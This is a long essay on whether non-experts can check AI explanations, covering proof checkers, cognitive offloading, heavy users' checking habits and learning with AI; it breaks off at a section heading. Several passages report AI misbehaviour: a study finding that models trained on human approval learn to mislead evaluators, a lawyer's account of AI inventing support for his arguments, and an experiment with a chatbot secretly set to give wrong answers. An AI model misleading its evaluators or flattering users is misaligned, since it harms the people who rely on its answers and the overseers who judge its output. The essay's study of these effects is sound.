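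AI can also become more persuasive without becoming more accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found this in models trained on human approval, a standard method, when people checked the answers under a time limit. People's rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24% on reading questions and 18% on programming. A critic trained the same way could have the same fault.

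All of these experiments had an answer key, but many of the questions on which a novice would most like a critic's help don't have one. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well AI models judge proposals for AI safety research, where nobody can look up which idea is better. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The team kept 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers strongly preferred one. Claude Fable 5 picked the same proposal as the researchers 60% of the time, and the team estimated that another researcher would do so 77% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and with only 92 pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from that.

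Some readers objected that the test may understate the abilities of both the researchers and the models, because the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and the models had little time to think and no web search. The labels also record which proposals experts prefer, and these may not be the ones that work. Still, a novice who relied on Fable 5 to choose between two proposals would have done little better than chance.

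AI does far better at research when an experiment returns a number. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods to reduce faults such as deception in other models, with public benchmarks to score the results. The best of the agents' methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured how efficiently models design a series of experiments on a fixed problem. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing power an estimated 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human experts. These tasks also differ from judging proposals in other ways, but the contrast fits the idea that a second AI is a better substitute for expertise where an outside test can also catch that AI's mistakes.

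### Proof checkers

Mathematics has the most powerful substitute for expertise. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is one checked exhaustively, down to the basic rules of logic, in practice by computer. The program mathematicians use most is Lean, whose small core, the kernel, must accept every step. If it does, the theorem as written in Lean follows, even if no human has read the proof.

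Writing proofs in this form used to be slow. Hales notes that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns how densely spheres can be packed, took about 20 years of human work. AI has cut the time to days. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines of Lean.

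Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who had a five-year grant for a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, compiled an AI's 13-million-line proof of it on a machine with 96 processor cores. He reported in *FLT* (2026), a post on his Xena blog, that it checks out. This is about the strongest case for checking without expertise, since nobody had to read the code and a person with no grasp of number theory could have run the same program.

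A person without expertise could not tell whether a proof checker had checked the right theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false. It lets *a*, *b* and *c* be any natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this as a properly written statement but would reject any proof of it. Accidentally making a statement weaker than intended is more dangerous, because the weaker statement can have a valid proof.

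Something like this has happened, although without deception. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an unreleased model, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Of 290 theorems with code, Xena counts about 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who doesn't know Lean might well see that the code compiles and assume that the computer had checked the conjecture.

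An expert can usually compare the two statements quickly, but not always. In October the company Axiom announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose usual proof runs to thousands of pages. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's code proves the theorem.

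Where a formal proof exists, it rules out the kind of mistake that people easily miss. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error broke the argument of one paper and a construction that two others used. None of the three had Lean code. Lean is itself software and has had bugs, so its developers recommend running proofs through several independent checkers (Breitner, *Riemann con leche*, 2026).

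A certificate also shows that a theorem is true without helping anyone understand why. Buzzard wrote that we learn "essentially nothing" mathematically from Anthropic's proof, since number theorists were already sure of the theorem and the formal version follows the published argument. He still plans to make a guide to help people explore the modern proof. A mathematician who wants to use a theorem usually needs only the certificate, but someone who asks for an explanation wants to understand something, and 13 million lines of Lean don't give her that understanding.

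Outside mathematics, the hard part is writing down what one wants proved. Langley (2026) argues in *We have proof automation now* that once the statement about a program is correct, only the existence of a proof matters, and that AI can now supply the proofs. But stating everything an app should and shouldn't do can be as much work as writing the app. Benefits rules are more promising because they are already written down. The public-sector accountability framework mentioned earlier puts California's food-aid rules into logical form so that a solver can test whether a justification agrees with them. The solver could catch the false rule about medical costs, provided that whoever entered the rules included the exception for disabled people.

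### How far the substitutes reach

The subjects below run from the easiest for an outsider to check to the hardest.

| Subject | What a person without expertise can do | What still takes expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Solved puzzle | Check the whole answer | Nothing |
| Mathematical proof | Run a proof checker | Judging whether the formal statement is the intended one, and understanding why it is true |
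| Software | Use it and run existing tests | Finding faults that the tests don't cover, such as security holes |
| Benefits refusal | Use a calculator, reapply, look up a rule that a critic names | Noticing exceptions when nothing points to them, and marking the sample behind a track record |
| Policy analysis | Check sums and sources, ask who paid for it | Judging the comparisons and noticing what the analysis omits |
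| Research proposal | Ask several experts | Nearly everything else |

Ethics and aesthetics may lie beyond the last row if, as Nguyen suspects, they are cognitive islands.

AI is likely to improve faster towards the top of the table. Wei argues that AI is easier to train on tasks that are easier to verify, because training needs a signal of success. If he is right, AI explanations will become most reliable where people least need to judge them, and a larger share of the remaining mistakes will be in subjects where the substitutes are weak. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) describes a similar division in AI safety work, where AI can take over tasks with a numeric result that anyone can verify, but people still have to decide which numbers are worth improving.

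Most of the substitutes for expertise depend on a specialist's expertise. Once a specialist has built the benefits calculator, marked the sample of answers or read the Lean statement, thousands of people can check without knowing much. So fewer people need knowledge to check than it first appears, but those who build and maintain the checks still need it.

The table doesn't handle the reasons behind an automated decision well, because checking them depends on access to the system more than on expertise. A caseworker who knew no benefits law could correct the man's address, run his March claim again and see whether the refusal went away, as long as she had access. A specialist who knew every rule about back pay but couldn't use the system could tell her whether the refusal was lawful, but not what had caused it.

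## What happens to memory and understanding when people hand thinking to a tool?

The specialist who builds a benefits calculator or marks a sample of the assistant's answers needs to know the rules. According to the argument's second step, she learned them by working out claims herself, and she will lose some of that knowledge if a tool does the work for her. Psychologists tested versions of this idea on notes, saved files and search engines long before chatbots were common, and found both gains and losses.

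### Deciding what to hand over

In *Cognitive Offloading*, the psychologists Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert ask what leads people to offload mental work and how doing so affects their thinking. Suppose a caseworker needs the income limit for a family of four. She can try to remember it or open the manual. Her choice depends partly on how much effort each would take and partly on metacognition, her judgments about her own thinking. If she believes her memory for numbers is poor, she is more likely to open the manual.

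People can misjudge their own abilities, and so may choose badly between memory and a tool. Neuroscience News' *Using the Outside World to Save on Brainpower* lists this among Risko and Gilbert's main points. The research on reminders summarised in *Intention offloading* supports it, since people with less confidence in their memory are more likely to set reminders, however good their memory actually is.

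People's sense of their own memory still has some use, though. *A role for metamemory in cognitive offloading* describes four experiments in which people learned pairs of words and could save some of them on a computer. They tended to save the hardest pairs, and they remembered more as a result. Ngai and Gilbert (2026), in *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, found that a metacognitive exercise of five practice trials helped people choose better between memory and reminders.

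Someone who overrates her memory usually finds out when she forgets an appointment, but a caseworker can go years misjudging how well she understands benefits law. She may underrate herself and ask an AI assistant about claims she could have worked out, or overrate herself and accept its answer on a half-forgotten rule without checking the manual.

### Forgetting what the computer has saved

In 2011 Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner had 60 people type 40 trivia statements into a computer, such as that an ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain. Half the participants believed the computer would save what they typed, and half believed it would erase their typing. Those who expected the statements to be erased later recalled about 30% of them, compared with about 20% for those who thought the computer had saved them. Asking people to remember the statements made no significant difference.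 In another experiment, the computer filed each statement in a named folder, and people remembered which folder held a statement better than the statement itself.

The well-known failure to replicate this work concerns a different experiment in the same paper, in which Sparrow and her colleagues found that hard trivia questions made people slower to name the colour in which words such as "Google" appeared, as if the questions had made them think of computers. A team led by Colin Camerer repeated that experiment in 2018 with more people and did not find the effect. The replication in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"* (2020) did not find it either. Neither team tested whether people forget what they expect a computer to save. Schooler and Storm did so in 2021 and found that people remembered saved information less well than deleted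 information only if they saw the saving as reliable.

A 2024 meta-analysis, *Google effects on memory*, reported that people who already knew more were less susceptible to these effects. If so, novices lose the most, which would fit the argument that relying on AI erodes expertise. But the meta-analysis pooled different kinds of outcomes, including mental effort and people's opinions of their own memory, so it doesn't give a good estimate of how much people forget.

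Forgetting saved information isn't obviously harmful. Remembering which folder holds a statement, rather than the statement itself, seems quite a good use of limited memory. The forgetting may also be largely a matter of effort. *Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that people put less work into learning information when they can count on it being stored elsewhere.

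Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021), in *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, measured how offloading affects both speed and memory. Participants copied a pattern of twelve pictures from one window to another. Only one window was visible at a time, so they could either memorise several pictures at once or keep switching back to look. For half of the 172 participants, the original took two seconds to open. These participants looked at it less often and took longer over each pattern, 55 seconds against 49, even after the researchers subtracted the delays. In a surprise test afterwards, they put 7.1 of the twelve pictures back in the right place, against 5.9 for participants without the delay.

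In their third experiment, the researchers made some participants copy one picture at a time, which is about as much offloading as the task allows. They also warned half of all participants that a memory test was coming.

| How people copied | Warned of the test? | Seconds per pattern | Pictures placed correctly from memory (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they liked | No | 43 | 4.7 |
| As they liked | Yes | 45 | 5.2 |
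| One picture at a time | No | 35 | 1.8 |
| One picture at a time | Yes | 45 | 4.2 |

People who offloaded everything and expected no test remembered very little. Those who offloaded everything but expected a test remembered almost as much as people who had copied as they liked. Grinschgl and colleagues suggest that offloading freed some mental capacity, which this group used for learning. The learning also seems to have taken extra time, because they were about ten seconds slower per pattern than people who copied in the same way without a warning. A person can therefore use a tool heavily and still learn if she is trying to learn and takes the time, but a caseworker with thirty files is mostly trying to close them.

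### What offloading frees up

Benjamin Storm and Sean Stone (2015) showed that saving one thing can help people remember another. Participants studied a list of words in one computer file, then a list in a second file, and they remembered more of the second list if they had saved the first file before opening the second. The benefit disappeared when the computer did not save files reliably or when the first list was very short. A likely reason is that people who trust the computer to keep the first list can stop trying to remember it, which helps only if the list is long enough to take effort to remember. Similarly, an AI assistant that keeps track of income limits might leave a caseworker more attention for what the client is telling her.

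Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues (2022), in *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools*, conclude that reminders are highly effective too. Cash and colleagues distinguish skills, such as arithmetic or flying an aircraft, from basic abilities, such as attention and working memory. Practising a mental task usually makes people better at that task and little else, so they expect basic abilities to be as hard to erode as they are to improve. Schooling does seem to raise these abilities a little, and Cash and colleagues leave open what would happen after decades of reliance on AI, or if reliance began in early childhood. But they expect people who offload a skill entirely to lose it or never gain it, and checking an AI's explanation depends much more on skills and knowledge than on attention.

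Calculators are the most encouraging precedent. In 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined 79 studies of calculators in schools and found that pupils who used them alongside ordinary teaching generally got better at pencil-and-paper arithmetic. The exception was the American fourth grade, at about age nine, where sustained use seemed to hold back average pupils' basic skills. Aimee Ellington's 2003 meta-analysis of 54 studies found that pupils improved at calculation and problem solving when calculators were part of lessons and tests. When the tests excluded calculators, the results were mixed, but she found no sign that calculators had hindered pupils' skills.

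The comparison with AI is weaker than it looks. *The calculator analogy* (2026) concludes that much depends on teaching and context, and teachers controlled both. They decided when pupils could use a calculator, usually after the pupils had learned to add. A calculator also leaves the pupil to decide which sum to do. The caseworker handling the woman's taxi fares left the equivalent step, working out which rule applies, to the assistant. And because calculators almost never get a sum wrong, a pupil who can no longer do long division loses little by trusting one.

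### Handing over the explanation

Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, argue that older tools took over single mental functions and often led people to reorganise their thinking without any decline. They say generative AI now also explains, weighs evidence and evaluates alternatives. Both claims are arguments rather than findings. Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon (2026), in *A Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition*, reviewed more than 500 studies and saw a similar shift. Research on earlier technology mostly describes disruptions to how people allocate their mental resources, while early work on generative AI points to possible harm to higher-order thinking and to people's ability to monitor their own thinking. They describe this harm as hypothesised.

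Search engines already supplied explanations, though a person had to find them. Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil (2015) asked some people to look up answers to questions such as how a zip works, and others to answer without the internet. Both groups then rated how well they could explain things in unrelated subjects, such as why cloudy nights are warmer. Those who had searched rated themselves higher. The pattern held in nine experiments, including some where the searches turned up no useful answer.

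Fisher and his colleagues tested whether the searchers were just counting the internet as part of what they knew. They asked people to choose, from a series of brain scans, the one that would match their own brain while they answered questions. Searchers chose scans with more activity, which suggests that they thought the knowledge was in their heads. Adrian Ward reported a similar result in 2021. People who had used Google to answer general knowledge questions expected to do better on a later test without it than people who had not used Google.

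An AI explanation is easier to get than a search result and usually fits the question better, so it could plausibly produce the same illusion. After reading the assistant's clear account of the medical deduction, the caseworker may feel she understands the deduction and see little reason to open the manual.

Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun tested what people learn from AI-generated answers in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), which reports seven experiments with 10,462 participants. Hedrih (2026) describes several of them in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*. In the first, 1,104 people used either Google or ChatGPT to learn how to plant a vegetable garden, then wrote advice for a friend. In the second, 1,979 people typed a single query and received the same information, either as a set of linked websites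 or as a ChatGPT-style summary. A third compared ordinary Google results with Google's AI summaries.

People who learned from AI summaries spent less time learning and felt they had learned less. The advice they gave was shorter and more alike from one person to the next. infoDOCKET (2025) reports that 1,501 other people, who did not know where the advice came from, found the advice based on AI less helpful, informative and trustworthy. Adding links to the summaries didn't eliminate these differences. Melumad writes on ScienceAlert that once people had a summary, they weren't motivated to look at the original sources.

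The second experiment is the most informative, because it rules out the possibility that ChatGPT had supplied less or worse information. Melumad and Yun argue that people build knowledge by opening sources, comparing them and combining them, and that a summary does this for them. But people who give thin advice don't always know less. The participants received the same pay however good their advice was, and those who had done less of the work may also have cared less about writing it up. The evaluators also rated how trustworthy the advice seemed, not whether it was right.

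In *Cognitive ease at a cost*, Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024) asked 91 university students whether nanoparticles in sunscreen are a problem, a question on which the evidence conflicts. The students researched it with either Google or ChatGPT-3.5, an early model, and wrote a recommendation with reasons. Those who used ChatGPT found the work easier but gave weaker arguments. Weighing conflicting evidence is much closer to checking an explanation than remembering gardening tips is. However, the ChatGPT users may have argued less well only because they had read less.

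A newer experiment found no clear loss. In *Learning and Engaging With AI*, Marois, Lavallée and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to write short answers to questions such as what threatens sea turtles. Half used the web, and the other half used a small chatbot whose answers they could check online. The web group reported more effort. On a surprise memory test about half an hour later, the web group remembered 51% of the answers and the chatbot group 43%, but with so few people this difference could easily be due to chance.

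Within the chatbot group, the 17 people who had checked at least one answer online remembered 51%, and the 10 who had checked none remembered 30%. That fits the idea that critical engagement can replace some of the lost work. But participants chose whether to check, so the checkers may already have been more diligent or more interested.

### Recall and judgement

Forgetting a fact doesn't always make a person a worse checker. If the caseworker forgets the income limit but knows that the manual lists it, she can still check any answer that depends on it. But she can't doubt the answer about the taxi fares unless she remembers the exception for disabled clients, or at least that there are exceptions. The saved-file and picture-copying experiments matter to the argument only where a person needs to remember a fact to become suspicious, and the researchers didn't test facts of that kind. They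 tested trivia and the positions of kitchenware, which connect to nothing else a person knows, whereas benefits rules have purposes that help people remember them.

The experiment in *Offloading Memory Leaves Us Vulnerable to Memory Manipulation* does test whether people notice false information. People stored information outside their heads, and the researchers secretly added an item to what they had stored. People rarely noticed, and they often came to remember the false item as real. The caseworker could take in the false rule about age and medical costs in much the same way, and later "remember" it when she checks another claim. But the effect on her might well be smaller, because few people expect anyone to tamper with their own notes, and a caseworker should be warier of an AI.

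Fisher and his colleagues' work bears on whether people try to check, since someone who overrates her understanding is likely to stop too soon. The studies by Melumad and Yun and by Stadler and colleagues come closest to measuring understanding, and their results favour the argument, but participants produced their own advice and arguments rather than looking for mistakes in someone else's. To test directly whether people can find mistakes, researchers could teach one group the medical deduction through AI explanations and another from the manual, then give both the false answer about taxi fares and count how many people in each group object.

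## Do heavy users of language models check answers less?

Checking an AI's answer takes effort as well as knowledge. A caseworker who knows every exception to the medical deduction may still pass on a false rule if she only skims the assistant's answer. People could get worse at catching AI's errors before they forget anything, just by reading its answers less critically. Since 2025, several research groups have looked for signs of this in people who use chatbots a lot.

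### What users report

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 319 people who used AI tools at work at least once a week. The researchers, from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, asked each person for three real examples of this use and kept 936 of them, including legal letters and meeting summaries. For each example, people said whether they had thought critically about the task. They also rated their confidence in the AI, in their own ability to do the task without it, and in their ability to evaluate what it produced.

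People reported critical thinking in 59% of the examples. Each extra point of confidence in the AI, on a five-point scale, roughly halved the odds that they reported any. An extra point of confidence in themselves, or in their ability to evaluate the output, raised the odds by about a third. General trust in AI was not a significant predictor. Akgun and Toker (2026), in *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?*, interpret these results to mean that the effect of confidence on critical engagement depends on what a person is confident about.

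People's written answers suggest why some didn't check. Eighty-three trusted the AI with the task, and 44 had no time, including a sales representative who had to meet a daily quota or risk losing the job. Fifty-eight had trouble inspecting the AI's answers, often because they didn't know the subject. But 114 people described comparing AI answers with outside sources, including a nurse who checked a leaflet for diabetic patients against her hospital's guidelines.

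Everyone in this survey used AI every week, so it can't show whether heavy users check less than light users. Two other surveys compared people who use AI more with people who use it less. Michael Gerlich's 2025 survey of 666 people, which *PAUSE* (2026) cites, found that those who used AI tools more scored lower on critical thinking. Younger people used AI more and scored lower than older people, so age may explain some of the correlation.

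In *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities. Students who used AI more in their coursework reported less reflection, less critical thinking and less need to understand why things work. Students whose use was one standard deviation above average reported about two thirds of a standard deviation less reflection than average. Students who trusted AI more also used it more.

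Two of this paper's estimates fall outside their own confidence intervals. The estimated effect of use on the need for understanding is −0.21, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.34, which looks like a lost minus sign. The estimated effect of trust on reflection is −0.39, with an interval from −0.54 to −0.45, and changing the signs doesn't fix that. The general pattern probably holds, but the exact effect sizes may not be reliable.

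### Reported effort and real ability

Self-reported effort is a poor guide to how well someone checks an answer. An experienced caseworker who spots the missing exception in a second would truthfully report almost no effort, while a new recruit might puzzle over the same answer for ten minutes, report a lot of effort and still miss the mistake.

Lee and colleagues also noticed that respondents sometimes confused using less effort with thinking less critically, especially when they were happy with the AI's answer. Someone who copies an AI's paragraph without changes may have judged it carefully and decided that it was fine. Respondents said AI had reduced the effort of evaluating and checking quality in 55% of the examples, left it the same in 29% and increased it in 16%. A lawyer in the survey said that the AI tended to make things up to agree with him, so he had to spend valuable time verifying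 its answers.

Better questionnaires would help only a little. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) points out that researchers have mostly relied on general critical thinking tests that predate AI and miss particular demands, such as judging text that is fluent but wrong.

The few studies that measured performance are mostly small. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over about six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. Daily AI use rose from 52% of the first group to 96% of the last. Participants also worked on four mathematical problems of increasing difficulty, and their accuracy fell from 95% on the easiest to 48% on the hardest. On the hardest problem, the share who believed their answer was right was about 35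 percentage points higher than the share who got it right. Fewer people thought they could prove their answer than thought it was correct.

The study can't show whether relying on ChatGPT leads people to believe answers they can't verify, because it had no comparison group and hard problems are hard with or without AI. The researchers asked about confidence only when a participant had used ChatGPT on the problem, so the people who rated their confidence may differ from those whose answers count towards the accuracy figure. People also joined and left between the surveys, and with 23 participants, one person shifts a percentage by more than four points. The researchers ran no statistical tests and describe the work as a pilot.

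Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, tried to measure mental effort directly. They assigned each of 54 people to use a chatbot, a search engine or no tool for three essay-writing sessions, and recorded the electrical activity in their brains. Those with the chatbot had the weakest connectivity, meaning that activity at different points on the scalp was less closely linked, and they struggled to quote from their own essays. In a fourth session, 18 people switched. Those who went from the chatbot to no tool showed reduced connectivity in some frequency bands, which the researchers took as a sign that they were under-engaged.

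The study attracted a lot of attention, and Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* reported scientists' warnings against reading too much into it. In a comment on the paper, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) estimated that a study with this design needs about 159 participants. They also found that Kosmyna and colleagues had run up to 1,000 statistical tests without explaining how they chose them, and had contradicted themselves about which group quoted its essays more accurately in the fourth session. The brain measure counted connections that were significantly stronger in one group than in another, so a group with fewer of them didn't necessarily have weaker activity overall.

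Stanković and colleagues raise a further problem with the idea of "cognitive debt", the phrase in the paper's title for a harm that builds up as people use AI. If handing over more of the work creates more debt, the search-engine group should have been somewhat worse at quoting its essays than the group with no tool, but it did just as well. Reciting one sentence from an essay is also a weak test of whether somebody understood it.

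*Exploring The Interaction-Outcome Paradox* (2025) offers a more hopeful reading, in which a chatbot may spare people the work of piecing together search results and let them concentrate on what they don't yet understand, so they could reach a similar understanding with less effort. Nobody had tested this hypothesis directly when the paper appeared. In *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior* (2026), people with more access to AI spent longer writing, and most began on their own before asking for help, but each group had only eight people.

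Participants in the essay studies didn't have to find mistakes in what the chatbot wrote, so even a large, careful replication of Kosmyna and colleagues' experiment would show only how hard people work while writing with AI. Testing whether they catch its errors would require a different task.

### When it makes sense not to check

If a caseworker asks an AI assistant forty questions a week and gets about two wrong answers, checking every answer for ten minutes will take her nearly seven hours, assuming she recognises the errors. If the assistant improves from 95% to 99% accuracy, she will need more than sixteen hours of checking to find each error. That might be worthwhile for an error about a man's income support, but surely not for one in the tone of an email. As AI gets better, a sensible person will check less, and this will appear in surveys as a decline in critical thinking.

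Many of the people in Lee and colleagues' survey reasoned like this, and 55 of them mentioned tasks that seemed trivial, such as social media posts. The researchers argue that people who think critically only when the stakes are high will be out of practice when they need to. They base this on Bainbridge and on older research into how skills fade, since their own survey couldn't test it. If they are right, skipping any one check could be reasonable even though the habit of skipping them is harmful.

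In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested whether people trust AI too much by controlling when a chatbot was wrong. In three experiments, 1,372 people worked on puzzles adapted from a standard test in which the obvious answer is wrong. A classic example asks what a ball costs if a bat and a ball together cost $1.10 and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people think of ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The right answer is five cents. Participants could consult the chatbot on each puzzle, and hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one.

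In the first experiment, people without the chatbot got 46% of the puzzles right. People with it got 71% right when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5% right when it was set to give wrong ones. They were also more confident than people working alone, 77% against 65%. When people consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer, they adopted that answer about 80% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", or adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

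The 80% figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because the chatbot offered mistakes that people tend to make anyway, and those working alone got more than half the puzzles wrong. The fall in accuracy from 46% to 31.5% is a fairer measure. Shaw and Nave also counted anyone who repeated a wrong answer as having surrendered, although some of them may have thought about it and agreed. Still, anyone who can add can test the ten-cent answer, so this is the clearest evidence that people fail to check even when checking takes no expertise.

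Accepting the chatbot's wrong answers was not necessarily lazy, because people with good experience of chatbots had little reason to expect one that was wrong about half the time. In the third experiment, some participants earned a small bonus for each correct answer and learned after every puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% among participants without bonus or feedback. So people accepted some of the wrong answers because they weren't trying or didn't know the chatbot was unreliable, and they could correct this quickly. But participants with the bonus and feedback still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, though they had only about seven puzzles in which to learn. Because they got the bonus and feedback together, nobody can tell which of them helped.

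In the second experiment, a limit of thirty seconds per puzzle made everyone less accurate. This fits the sales representative's comment about having no time to think about the AI's answers, and it suggests that an office could change how much its staff check those answers without changing the staff or the software.

### Who chooses to use AI

People who dislike checking may choose to use AI more. In that case a survey would find that heavy users check less even if AI had changed nobody's habits. Choudhuri and colleagues write that AI use "affected" students' thinking, but students who never much liked reflecting on their coursework have an obvious reason to give it to ChatGPT. The researchers acknowledge that a one-time questionnaire can't distinguish these possibilities.

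Some evidence points to this kind of self-selection. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who said they enjoyed effortful thinking consulted the chatbot less often. In the second, the same tendency was weaker and not statistically significant. Lee and colleagues found that people who generally reflect on their work were much more likely to report critical thinking when they used AI, which suggests they already had the habit.

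| Study | Did the researchers measure ability? | Did they know when the AI was wrong? | Could people who dislike checking explain the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | No, self-reports only | No | Partly, though the analysis allowed for how reflective people said they were |
| Gerlich | Questionnaire scores, not work with AI | No | Yes |
| Choudhuri and colleagues | No, self-reports only | No | Yes |
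| Hümmer and colleagues | Yes, on four problems | No | Yes |
| Kosmyna and colleagues | Partly, by asking people to quote their essays | No | No, because the researchers assigned the tools |
| Shaw and Nave | Yes, on puzzles | Yes | No for the effect of having the chatbot, yes for differences between frequent and rare users |

Shaw and Nave's experiments do best on all three counts, but each lasted a single session. They show that people with a chatbot to hand often don't check it, but not that months of use make people check less than they used to. The surveys cover long-term habits but can't show what caused them. *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI*, a 2025 synthesis of work in this area, describes causal tests of AI's effect on critical thinking as an important direction for research. Randomised trials of what learners can do once the AI is gone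 come closer to such tests.

### Do people with less skill rely on AI more?

The results above give some support to the fourth step of the argument, that people who know less rely on AI more. In Lee and colleagues' survey, people with less confidence in their own ability reported less critical thinking. Some doubted they could check grammar or write a legal letter themselves, so they accepted the AI's version by default. One participant said it was hard to tell whether the AI was right without knowing the topic.

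This is evidence about confidence, though, and Lee and colleagues caution that a person's confidence may not match their expertise, which they didn't test. An overconfident novice and an expert would look the same in their data, and the novice might well put a lot of effort into checking and still miss every error.

Shaw and Nave measured ability with a two-minute reasoning test. In the first experiment, people who scored lower were more likely to adopt the chatbot's wrong answers, but not significantly more likely to consult it. The second experiment found no link between scores and either behaviour. With all three experiments combined, higher scorers were better at rejecting wrong answers. Weaker reasoners therefore relied on the AI more in the sense that they accepted more of its mistakes, but this may only reflect the argument's first step, that people who can't see an error can't reject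 it. A spiral would also require less able people to hand over more of their work and so lose more practice, and these experiments show little sign of that. The test measured skill at short puzzles, which is not the same as knowledge of a subject.

At first sight, Choudhuri and colleagues' results point the other way. Students who were more confident with computers used AI more, as did students who enjoyed technology and tolerated risk. The researchers had not expected these students to be the most prone to disengage. But being good with computers is different from knowing the subject. A student who is excellent with software but weak in organic chemistry might use ChatGPT heavily for chemistry for both reasons.

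How difficult a task feels may also matter. In the last of Hümmer and colleagues' surveys, 74% of participants said they used AI for difficult problems, 57% for simple ones and 48% for complex ones. People seem to turn to AI when they struggle, but perhaps stop expecting it to help when a problem becomes too complex. Someone whose skills fade could plausibly find more problems difficult and so use AI more often, but none of these studies observed this.

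In their discussion section, Choudhuri and colleagues propose a "cognitive debt cycle" that is nearly the same as the four-step argument, but they did not observe it, because each student answered the questionnaire only once. To test it, researchers would have to measure people's knowledge of a subject, measure their reliance on AI some months later, and then measure their knowledge again. They would also need to randomise something, such as which students get practice without AI, or self-selection would bias the result.

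The evidence so far supports a weaker claim than the fourth step makes. People who doubt their ability at a task tend to question AI less on that task. It is unknown whether people who have *lost* knowledge then rely on AI more.

### What heavy users learn

Heavy use also teaches people something about AI. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired people to read 300 non-fiction articles and say whether a person or an AI had written each one. Five of them often used AI for writing. The majority vote of those five was wrong about only one article, making it more accurate than most of the automatic detectors the researchers tried. It stayed accurate even when the researchers had paraphrased the AI text or edited it to seem more human. The five had no training or feedback. They relied heavily on words that AI tends to use, and also noticed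 more complex features of the writing.

The AI articles came from older models, including GPT-4o, and articles from newer models may be harder to spot. The result could also reflect self-selection, since people who write a lot with AI may have been careful readers already. But it is good evidence that people can pick up a subtle skill just by using AI.

Recognising AI writing could help heavy users a little in judging whether an explanation is true. If a colleague's memo cites a rule about medical costs and the caseworker recognises the style of an AI, she has a reason to look the rule up. But when she asks the assistant herself, she already knows that an AI wrote the answer, and true and false explanations come in the same style.

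People may learn to recognize AI writing more easily than they learn to judge its accuracy because they get more feedback on style. Daily chatbot users know that an AI wrote every answer in the chat window, so each answer is a labelled example of AI style, but nobody labels the answers true or false. The caseworkers in Gosciak and colleagues' study saw many of their chatbot's suggestions but never learned which were wrong, and their impression of its accuracy was almost unrelated to how accurate it was.

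A few of the people Lee and colleagues surveyed had learned what kinds of mistakes AI makes. A concert director had noticed that the programmes it suggested were often too American for the audience. A lawyer had learned that it invents information to support whatever he is arguing. Both therefore knew where to look when checking its work. But the concert director recognised the problem from knowing the repertoire, and the lawyer had taken the time to verify its answers. A heavy user who knows little about the subject and never looks anything up would have few chances to learn what mistakes to expect.

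## Do learners who use AI still gain the knowledge that checking needs?

The concert director and the lawyer who had learned where AI goes wrong knew their subjects before they started using it. A caseworker who joins the benefits office this year has to learn the rules while an AI assistant answers her questions, so she risks never-skilling, or not gaining the expertise in the first place. Researchers can test for this fairly directly by teaching people something new, giving half of them AI, and then examining everyone without it.

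### How effort and mistakes build knowledge

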